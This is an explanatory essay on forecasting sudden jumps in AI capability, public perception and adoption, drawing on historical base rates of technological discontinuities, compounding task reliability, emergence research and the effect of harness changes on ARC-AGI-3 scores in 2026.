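# Forecasting the next sudden jump in AI capability and public perception, and preparing for it as an individual

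## What counts as a jump

A jump, or step change, in artificial intelligence (AI) is a change much larger than the previous trend would have produced in the same time. It can be a change in what AI systems can do, what the public believes about them, or how much people use them. These change at different speeds, and any one can jump while the others hardly move. Forecasters want to know when the next jump will come and how big it will be. For everyone else the question is mostly practical, because a mortgage or a degree lasts for years and a jump may come partway through.

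### Models, products and benchmarks

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. An AI model is a computer program that has learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make a frontier model. They first collect and clean enormous quantities of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run the model over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. Whenever the model makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. In post-training, developers refine the model with examples of good work in a particular area and with rewards for good answers. For mathematics and programming,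 where software can check an answer, the reward can depend simply on whether the answer is correct. In early 2026, the resources for building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Before the public can use a trained model, developers wrap it in a product, with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with this kind of interface. A company may run a model internally for months before releasing it, so the date an ability first exists often differs from the date outsiders can try it. Capability can also improve without a new model. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when the developer gives them more computing time. Improving the harness, the software that manages a model's tools, memory and attempts,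 can have a similar effect.

Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Benchmarks make it possible to track progress, but only as reliably as the tests measure it. Some test questions turn up in the training data, which inflates scores. Automated tests under controlled conditions also tend to overstate how useful a system is in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They cite a study in which an AI agent wrote working code that people still had to put considerable effort into documenting, formatting and bringing up to standard. Models also often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND. After that, the score stays flat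 however fast the models improve. A leap on a single benchmark is therefore decent but not conclusive evidence of a leap in capability.

### Three curves

It helps to chart capability, perception and use separately. Capability is what the best systems can do. Perception is what the public believes they can do and how it feels about that.

Public perception of AI can shift for reasons other than capability. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) uses company websites, blog posts and interviews by prominent Silicon Valley figures, and *New York Times* articles to reconstruct how chatbots became an object of hype. Bareis found that well-placed promoters, a media frenzy, the public and politics reinforced one another. A more recent case is Moltbook, a social network populated by more than a million AI agents, which drew wide public attention in late January 2026. Sarma and colleagues recount that security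 researchers then found exposed databases and activity largely directed by people, so beliefs about AI had shifted a lot in response to very little capability.

Use is easier to count, but the answer depends on the measure. The number of users can grow quickly while the share of work hours spent using AI grows slowly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports a survey of over 2,000 American adults, half of whom had used an AI tool in the past week. In slides on the World Bank's website, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites a figure of about 40% of American adults using generative AI, along with an estimate that it takes up only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

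### The staircase

A smooth capability curve can look like a series of jumps to someone who checks it rarely. Suppose the best available model can complete tasks that take a skilled person five minutes, and that this length doubles every six months. Maria tries the best model, finds it too limited to be useful, and comes back every two years. Each time she returns, the best model can complete tasks 16 times as long as before.

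| Month | Length of task the best model completes | Length Maria has seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 6 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 12 | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 18 | 40 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 24 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 30 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 36 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 42 | 10 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
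| 48 | 21 hours 20 minutes | 21 hours 20 minutes |

Maria will sincerely report that AI stayed the same for two years, leapt sixteenfold, and then repeated the pattern. A colleague who tried the best model every six months would describe the same curve as a doubling each time, with no leap. In month 42, Maria underestimates AI by a factor of eight and has no way of noticing.

Something close to this happened in 2025. Models that reason at length before answering had been on the market for nearly a year, but hardly anyone was using them. Then, with GPT-5, OpenAI made ChatGPT switch between models automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically, as Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. For many users the ability must have seemed new. The same release disappointed people who had expected a leap in capability, and some of them grew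 more sceptical about AI in general.

### Jump, break or steep trend

Suppose a capability score has risen by 10 points a year for several years. People who call its next change dramatic might mean three different things.

- **A jump** is a one-off change in level. The score gains 20 extra points in a month and then goes back to 10 points a year. The new line runs parallel to the old one, 20 points higher. This jump is worth two years of progress, since the old trend would have needed two years to produce it.
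- **A break** is a lasting change in slope. No single month looks remarkable, but the score now gains 20 points a year instead of 10. It stands 10 points above the old line after one year and 50 points above it after five.
- **A steep but steady trend** involves no departure from the past at all. A score that has always gained 40 points a year gains another 40.

Suppose the old trend is y = a + bt, where b is the yearly gain. After a jump of size J, the line is y = a + bt + J. After a break at time T, when the slope changes to c, it is y = a + bt + (c − b)(t − T). The extra term is constant after a jump but keeps growing after a break.

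The distinction matters because it changes the forecast date of every later milestone. Take a milestone 100 points above today's score. On the old trend it is ten years away. If a 20-point jump happens today, it is eight years away, and if the slope doubles today, it is five. On the steep steady trend it is two and a half years away, which a forecaster could have worked out earlier by extending the line. So after a jump, a forecaster should shift the line and keep its slope, and after a break, change the slope. On a steep steady trend, the forecaster should keep extending the same line, however impressive the latest gain looks. None of this gives the date of the next jump. Extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus, as Sarma and colleagues note, so a forecaster needs other evidence, such as the base rate (how often such events have happened in comparable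 past cases).

Telling the three apart takes time. In the example, the jump and the break both put the score 20 points above the old line after two years, so someone who measured the score only on the day of the change, before either had any effect, and again two years later could not tell which had occurred. A single surprising result may just be noise.

The choice of scale can also mislead. Many measures of AI grow exponentially, so a steady trend in them means a constant doubling time. Maria's table contains no jump or break, although the last six months added more hours than all the earlier months combined. One real measure of this kind is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months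 from 2019 to 2025, and Sarma and colleagues add that newer data suggested a faster pace. If a faster pace lasted, it would be a break, even if no single model was startling.

Continuous progress can still be fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Growth would average about 19% a year over those four years.

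### Salience, concern and behaviour

The perception curve needs to be split further, into salience and concern. Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds, and concern is how worried they are when they think about it. The poll question "What is the most important problem facing the country?" measures salience, while "How worried are you about AI?" measures concern. The two can diverge for years. A person may tell every interviewer that she is very worried about AI but not think about it between interviews. A dramatic news story can then get people talking about AI for two weeks without changing their opinions of it.

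Behaviour is different from both and covers what people do, such as paying for a subscription, switching courses or moving their savings. Worried people may use AI every day because their employer expects it, and enthusiasts may only ever use the free version.

People can even misjudge their own experience. In a randomised trial that METR ran with early-2025 tools, experienced software developers worked 19% slower with AI assistance but believed, having just done the work, that it had made them 20% faster. The tools have changed a lot since, so 19% is not a current estimate, but the developers' error is a reason to give measurements of work more weight than surveys in which people report that AI has transformed it.

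### Speed of improvement and speed of spread

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, published in April 2026, distinguishes takeoff, which concerns how quickly capabilities improve once AI reaches human level on key cognitive tasks, from diffusion, which concerns how quickly existing capabilities transform the economy. Language models did most of the drafting of that review, and the human authors directed, checked and revised it. The distinction is also useful well below human level. Diffusion here means the spread of a technology through workplaces and households after it becomes available.

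If AI capabilities improve fast but spread slowly, the economy carries on much as before, and someone watching only her own workplace would miss the progress in laboratories. Some observers find this case especially worrying because outsiders would see little until the developers decided to deploy their systems. If capabilities improve slowly but spread fast, offices and schools can change a great deal without any striking new model, a change that benchmark scores alone would not show.

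The same authors divide the path into capability existence, operational deployment and the onset of societal transformation, and use these stages to show that some forecasts only appear to conflict. A researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Narayanan and Kapoor use similar stages, which Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates with an example from law. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion.

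People disagree about how closely the stages are linked. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the barriers to adoption lie mostly outside the technology, in habits, organisations and laws, and that better models will not remove them. They give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the known drawbacks. They therefore think that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how convincing people find their view. However, software reaches users through the internet almost at once, and a sufficiently capable system might help its owners get past the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. Evidence from present systems cannot settle this, because the argument is about much stronger ones.

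*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a paper on the economic effects of rapid AI adoption, models capability as growing exponentially and adoption as following an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Let s be the share of all tasks that AI could do, and d the share of those that firms hand over to it, so that AI performs a share s × d of all tasks. The standard form of the curve is d(t) = D / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where D is the long-run ceiling, k the speed of diffusion and t₀ the moment of fastest growth. As an invented example, suppose s jumps overnight from 20% to 40% while d stays at 10%. AI goes from performing 2% of tasks to 4%, and most people notice nothing. If instead s stays at 20% and d climbs over some years from 10% to 50%, AI goes from 2% to 10% of tasks without any progress in capability. Near t₀ the climb is steep enough that many would call it a jump. The equation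 assumes that d depends only on time, so it leaves out the possibility that better AI speeds up its own adoption, which is the point in dispute.

### The "ChatGPT moment"

Since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, commentators have promised a "ChatGPT moment" for one field after another. In April 2024 the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge listed robotics, self-driving cars, music and video, and distinguished two possible meanings of the phrase, a surge of popular interest and a technical milestone. It found negligible public interest in all four fields. It also doubted that ChatGPT itself had been much of a technical milestone, since Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's leading researchers, had expected people to find it "unimpressive".

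A third reading is explosive adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. The columnist excerpted in OODA Loop's *Don’t hold your breath for robots’ ChatGPT moment* thinks explosive adoption of robots is a long way off. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said in January 2025 that the ChatGPT moment for general robotics was "just around the corner", and a year later that the one for physical AI was "nearly here". He might have meant capability, public interest or sales, and nobody can judge his forecasts until he says which.

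## How often technologies have jumped in the past

AI Impacts, a research project with founders from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, spent several years studying the history of technology to get a rough base rate for jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers technologies from pyramids to chess programs, and aimed to learn whether AI is likely to jump on the way to human-level performance.

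### How AI Impacts measured a jump

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. They asked on Facebook and Quora and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. Discover magazine reported that they also offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. For each suggestion they pursued, they looked for a metric with enough historical data. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, for instance, they needed figures for the pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. They dropped many suggestions because they found no usable data.

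AI Impacts then decided what the earlier trend had been at each data point. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data clearly followed another curve. They used the average rate of progress over a stretch of history chosen by judgement. They concluded that progress had sped up only after two surprising points in a row, and from the next point on they measured against the new, faster trend.

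For a linear trend, the size of a jump is

jump in years = (new value − previous value) ÷ yearly gain − years elapsed

Suppose a metric stands at 100 and has been rising by 2 a year. A year later it reads 132 instead of 102. At the old rate, that 32-point gain would have taken 16 years. It took one, so the jump equals 15 years of progress. If the researchers had judged the old trend to be exponential, at 2% a year, the jump would equal about 13 years.

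Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, it would give zero if the metric had stayed at 100 for 16 years and then risen to 132 overnight. The metric would only have caught up with its old trend, but anyone who lived through those 16 years would probably still call the change a jump.

AI Impacts recorded every jump worth at least ten years of progress and called those worth a century or more "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend. The researcher used no statistical test, but some filter was necessary because noisy or sparse data often produce apparent jumps.

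### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts' results, last updated in March 2021, cover 38 trends in about 21 areas. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and another 53 produced smaller or less robust ones. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one large, robust jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), an earlier blog post by one of the project's main authors, has the same central result, though it gives the number of trends as 37 in its opening and 38 in its summary.

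| Event | Metric | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
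| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

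Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The early atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. They used a newly discovered physical process, and the United States spent $23 billion in 2018 dollars to develop them. But AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, so whether nuclear weapons were a jump depends on the metric.

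The first transatlantic telegraph was a jump only for short messages. Ships took over a week to cross, while the cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

The transatlantic flight is more instructive for forecasters, because the underlying progress was gradual. Planes got faster every year, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The record then jumped to about four times the speed of the fastest liner, reflecting years of improvement all at once. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' 1903 plane would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it had had the range.

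The ballistic missile crossed a similar threshold. It is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. Grace thinks that someone who plotted rocket speeds alongside aircraft speeds could have predicted this jump. A jump of 500 years in one metric may therefore be quite foreseeable from another, for someone tracking the right one.

The jump sizes in the table are less certain than they look because they depend on the curve assumed for earlier progress. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts had no full record of ship sizes, so it used the British navy's largest warships as a stand-in. Their growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards a vertical line. On that curve, the Great Eastern was 11 to 13 years ahead.

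### Which metrics jump

Jumps were more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting small and doubtful ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that came close to measuring what a product was for, such as cotton ginned per day, had a large jump. This fits an argument in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which uses the AI Impacts work as its base rate. The paper argues that when many people are working hard on an overall goal, a leap on one subproblem usually leaves the others unsolved, so overall performance moves much less. It also acknowledges that a big enough change of paradigm could replace the subproblems altogether, in which case the historical rate might not apply.

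This is a reason to expect AI to jump more often on narrow benchmarks than in general usefulness. The two AI trends in the investigation contained no jump of ten years or more. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that did much to start the current era of AI, was only a few years ahead of its trend. Progress in chess was so smooth that a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. Two trends are very little evidence, and both predate today's language models.

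Some researchers doubt that performance jumps at all. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) concludes that no known results show statistically reliable jumps in performance, and that technologies improve exponentially over the long run. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, because the paper covers the price and performance of whole fields of technology, while most of the AI Impacts jumps are in narrower features. But it is fair to criticize AI Impacts for basing its list of ten on researchers' judgement instead of a statistical test. Grace would be surprised if more work added or removed more than three entries.

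In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the link a quick observation that still needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should watch the next few readings closely, because the rate of progress may well have changed too.

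### First versions are usually poor

A large jump on a metric can have little practical value. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts studied how major advances such as flight, penicillin and the laser came about, and found that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible (*Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, 2022). The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The 1858 telegraph cable, which represents more than two thousand years of progress in the table above, failed within weeks and was not replaced for eight years. The plane that made the first non-stop Atlantic crossing crash-landed in Ireland.

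He thinks this happens because inventors who want to reach a milestone sacrifice everything else to it. Someone who needs a plane to fly 1,600 miles will give up its ability to carry anything. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Their makers had scarce materials and a war to fight, and they solved most of the practical problems before the first test.

Technologies that start out poor often improve quickly. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945. After the laser was invented in 1960, it doubled every six months for over 15 years. Korzekwa also found that experts tended to disagree about which approach would work until one did, so such disagreement is weak evidence that an advance is far off.

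These patterns are impressions from a skewed sample, since most of his cases began as candidates for the AI Impacts list, and he puts the chance that at least one pattern is mostly wrong at about 50%. Still, they suggest that it may be a mistake to try a new kind of AI system, find it nearly useless and conclude that nothing has changed, because that kind of system may become useful within two years.

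### Sempere's fifty technologies

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its results cannot show how common they are across technologies. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate this in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. A prior is the probability a forecaster starts with before looking at the particular case. Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read briefly about each, and judged whether it had ever jumped. He thought that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps seemed big to him, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

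For the lower end of his range, Sempere assumed that only a third of the twelve would pass a stricter investigation like those by AI Impacts. That leaves four technologies out of 50, or 8%. An AI Impacts researcher noted in the comments that the project had studied eight of the same technologies. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. That is close to the third he assumed, though seven cases are too few to be strong evidence.

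To get a yearly rate, he measured how long each technology took to make its first big jump. He counted from 1750, around the beginning of the Industrial Revolution, or from the technology's invention if that came later. Excluding printing, the times ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which implies roughly a 1% chance of a jump each year. When he instead counted from the first mention of each technology, which for flight or printing was in the distant past, the average was 1,055 years and the rate fell tenfold, to 0.1%.

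The 1% also applies only to technologies that jump at some point in their history, and nobody knows beforehand which ones will. For a technology picked at random, Sempere multiplied the 1% by a roughly 10% chance of ever having a large, robust jump, which gives about 0.1% a year. For AI, he guessed a 30% chance of ever having such a jump and a 2% chance per year if so, which gives 0.6% a year. He says he did not derive the AI figures in a principled way.

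Both datasets have selection effects, and most of them push the rate up. AI Impacts chose trends that people already suspected of jumping, so it treats its 32% as at best an upper bound for ordinary trends. It also examined some trends over only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it, which would push the rate down. Wikipedia's editors were not looking for jumps, but they write about technologies they have heard of, and a dramatic advance can make a technology famous. Sempere's average wait leaves out technologies that have not yet jumped. He also suspects that his own interest in jumps led him to see too many. In the spreadsheet behind the estimate, *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) counts aviation as a big jump because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them", but another reader might well have scored it differently.

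### Turning the base rate into a forecast

If a metric has a probability p of jumping each year, the chance of at least one jump in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% a year, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Twenty such metrics have 100 chances to jump over five years. If they are independent, meaning that a jump in one doesn't change the chance of a jump in another, the probability of at least one jump is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

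| Assumed chance per year | One metric, five years | At least one of twenty independent metrics, five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 2% | 10% | 87% |

So forecasting that some measure of AI will jump by 2031 is very different from forecasting that a particular measure will, even at the same base rate. A forecaster who picks the measure afterwards can nearly always find one that jumped.

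Real AI metrics are far from independent. The same new model is tested on all of them, and whatever made it better at mathematics, such as more computing power or a better training method, has often made it better at programming too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single capability scale using their scores on many benchmarks, which would make little sense if the scores moved separately. If the twenty metrics behaved like four independent groups, the chance of at least one jump in five years would be 18%. If they all moved together, it would be 5%, the same as for a single metric.

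In each of these cases, about one of the twenty metrics jumps in five years on average, but the jumps are distributed differently. If the metrics are independent, at least one usually jumps in that time, and the jump rarely matters much. If they move together, most five-year periods contain no jumps, but in the rare exception nearly all the metrics jump at once. This second pattern is harder to prepare for because people can easily mistake the long quiet periods for safety.

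Sarma and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing several trend lines, such as growth in computing power and the length of tasks that models can complete, and becoming more confident when they agree. But agreement is weaker evidence when the trends share a cause, because they will agree even when that cause is about to change.

The base rate is also of limited use for forecasting AI because it covers only very large jumps. On the Rosetta Stone scale, the best models gain 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The smallest jump AI Impacts counts is ten years of progress, or ten such gaps in a single release. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret government project finishing with a budget of about $1 trillion, when the largest AI projects cost around $100 million. Spending on AI was already growing so fast that even this ten-thousandfold leap would have equaled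 slightly less than four years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to record. Neither dataset counts jumps of one or two years, which could easily change someone's job. These smaller jumps are presumably more common, but their rate has to be estimated from AI's own record.

### A jump for whom?

Another commenter on the same post rejected the whole exercise, arguing that with enough archives, hindsight and choice of variables, a researcher can make almost anything look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution. A few specialists may have watched a number climb for years, but that doesn't help most people if even the specialists didn't understand what it meant. He preferred to ask whether a change was abrupt for other large groups and for how they make decisions. For example, European shipbuilding may have progressed smoothly, but the result must have looked abrupt to the Aztecs.

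Sempere replied that he had not smoothed away any jumps. He counted radar as a big jump because heavy state funding made progress so fast, even though it improved a little at a time over several versions during the Second World War. Radar also met the commenter's own test, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies deployed it.

In a separate thread under the post, Sempere and other readers discussed whether GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had been a jump. Several commenters thought it hadn't, because OpenAI had noticed that language models improve predictably with scale and had built a larger one, and GPT-3 was roughly on trend on the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Sempere pointed out that it was ten times the size of the largest earlier model, which was only months old, and that it had crossed his threshold for "scarily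 good". Another commenter added that a model can be on trend at predicting text and still be a jump at writing code.

The objection is right that surprise depends on what a person has been watching, but that doesn't make jumps themselves subjective. If a jump were anything that surprised somebody, every technology would have jumped, because there is always somebody who wasn't following it, and the base rate would be a useless 100%. It is better to assess jumps and surprise separately. The years-of-progress method tests whether a metric left its trend, and the result is the same for everyone who accepts the metric and the trend. The missile of 1957 was a 500-year jump, yet a careful observer could have seen it coming. Maria, who tries the best AI model every two years, is astonished by progress that never leaves its trend.

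Base rates drawn from historical graphs will therefore understate how often most people are surprised. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) calls the trend in AI "steady rather than sudden, so institutions can plan for it". That view is reasonable for researchers who follow every release, but of little use to a school or small firm that last looked at AI in 2024. Looking more often would reduce the surprise with little effort, though it wouldn't reveal models that companies are still using only internally.

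## Why AI abilities can appear suddenly

AI abilities can appear to jump for at least four reasons. Steady progress can look sudden when a task needs many steps to go right or a test gives no credit for near misses. A system's abilities can also change within weeks if developers find a new way to train models or someone improves the software around an unchanged model.

### Long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. If its mistakes are independent and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing is pⁿ.

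| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

When a model's success rate on single steps rises from 80% to 95% and then to 99%, its success rate on whole 20-step tasks rises from 1% to 36% and then to 82%. A tester who checks single steps sees a fairly good model improve, while an office that hands over whole tasks would reasonably say that the model had suddenly started working.

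When a model's error rate per step is small, halving it roughly doubles the length of task the model can manage. The model finishes half of its tasks when they have about 0.69 ÷ (error rate) steps, which is 34 steps at a 2% error rate and 69 at 1%. The error rate is therefore more informative than the reliability, which rises only from 98% to 99%. This relationship may be part of the reason time horizons grow by doubling.

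Real tasks leave more room for error, because a worker can notice a mistake and fix it. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems still struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, so improvement in this skill could produce a jump. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of 20-step tasks. If it learned to fix half of its mistakes, it would finish 36%, even if its first attempts were no better. But if a model's mistakes cluster in the tasks it has misunderstood, it will finish more tasks than the formula predicts at low reliability, and the rise will be more gradual.

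### Tests without partial credit

Suppose a test requires five-digit answers and a model gets each digit right 60% of the time. It averages three correct digits per answer, but only 8% of its answers are entirely correct. When it gets 90% of digits right, it averages 4.5 correct digits, and 59% of its answers are entirely correct. A 50% increase in correct digits has produced a more than sevenfold increase in correct answers.

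Researchers have argued for years about emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability while a model's overall performance improves smoothly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to abilities that were absent in smaller language models but present in larger ones. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo asked whether these abilities were a "mirage" and attributed their sudden appearance to the choice of metric. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises the argument against emergence, which is that measures such as accuracy show no improvement until performance passes a threshold, while more sensitive, continuous measures show smooth and predictable gains. But other researchers tested this claim and still found sharp jumps with continuous measures.

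Watching models during training gives stronger evidence that some jumps are real. Kendiukhov describes a 2022 study in which Catherine Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models. After training on about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), every model with more than one layer abruptly became much better at using the earlier part of a text to predict what came next. At the same point, a mechanism called an induction head formed inside the model. If "Maria Lopez" appears early in a text and "Maria" appears again later, an induction head makes the model predict "Lopez". The researchers measured this ability on a continuous scale, where it rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, so all-or-nothing marking cannot explain the jump.

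Schaeffer and his colleagues identified a real source of false jumps, but it doesn't account for every jump. Kendiukhov argues that a model's loss, its average error in predicting its training text, is a better guide to its abilities than its size. Loss helps researchers compare models but not predict when a new ability will appear, because they usually learn what loss it requires only when a model first reaches that level. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to know the timing either. They think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically.

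Also, a smoother metric helps a forecaster only if someone was recording it before the jump. And partial credit makes sense for an essay, which is still mostly useful if one sentence in ten is bad, but not for a phone number, which is useless if one digit is wrong. For tasks like the phone number, users care about the jump in fully correct answers, however smoothly the accuracy of each digit improved.

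### New training methods

A new training method can quickly lift models above their old trend, partly because developers can apply it to models they already have. The computing power used for the method can also grow much faster than a company's total for a while. Suppose a method uses 1% of a company's computing power one year and 50% the next, while the total doubles. The method then gets 100 times as much computing power. It cannot grow that fast again because it already uses half the total, so progress may be very fast at first and then fall back towards the old rate.

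Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Giving systems more computing time to reason brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Leading systems reached gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, but the same generation of systems had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A new method may therefore greatly improve some abilities suddenly and hardly affect others.

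Training with rewards also has a threshold. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a hard problem and is rewarded only for a correct answer. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is a 0.6% chance that at least one of the 64 will be correct, so the training has almost nothing to reinforce. If it succeeds once in 100, the chance is 47%. A modest improvement in the underlying model can therefore make an ineffective training method effective, and each success then makes further successes more likely.

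Outsiders often can't tell whether a new method caused a jump in ability. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored several times as high as any earlier model on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Anthropic did not explain the gain. The Decoder, a technology news site, considered targeted data labelling and training with rewards plausible causes. A forecaster who doesn't know the cause can't judge how much more improvement to expect.

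### Better software around the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is also the best current example of how much a score can depend on the harness. It consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with the number needed by people, who can solve all the games.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* gave the best result as 0.37%, and ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, put it at 0.50% in a revised paper in April. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Anyone who extrapolated from these results would have expected scores to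 stay near zero for years.

| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at release | Standard | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The July figure for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort, so the model may be able to score higher at another level.

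OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% and looked for a cause in the harness. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. With the new settings, Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in the official harness.

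OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize has since measured a similar effect. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses for *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for the model to preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

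In the Standard harness, the new model raised OpenAI's score by 55 points in about eight weeks, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Changing the harness added another 37 points, bringing the score to 99.9%. Many reports compared 99.9% with 7.8% and so credited the model with both gains. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake and admits that the outlet had made it too.

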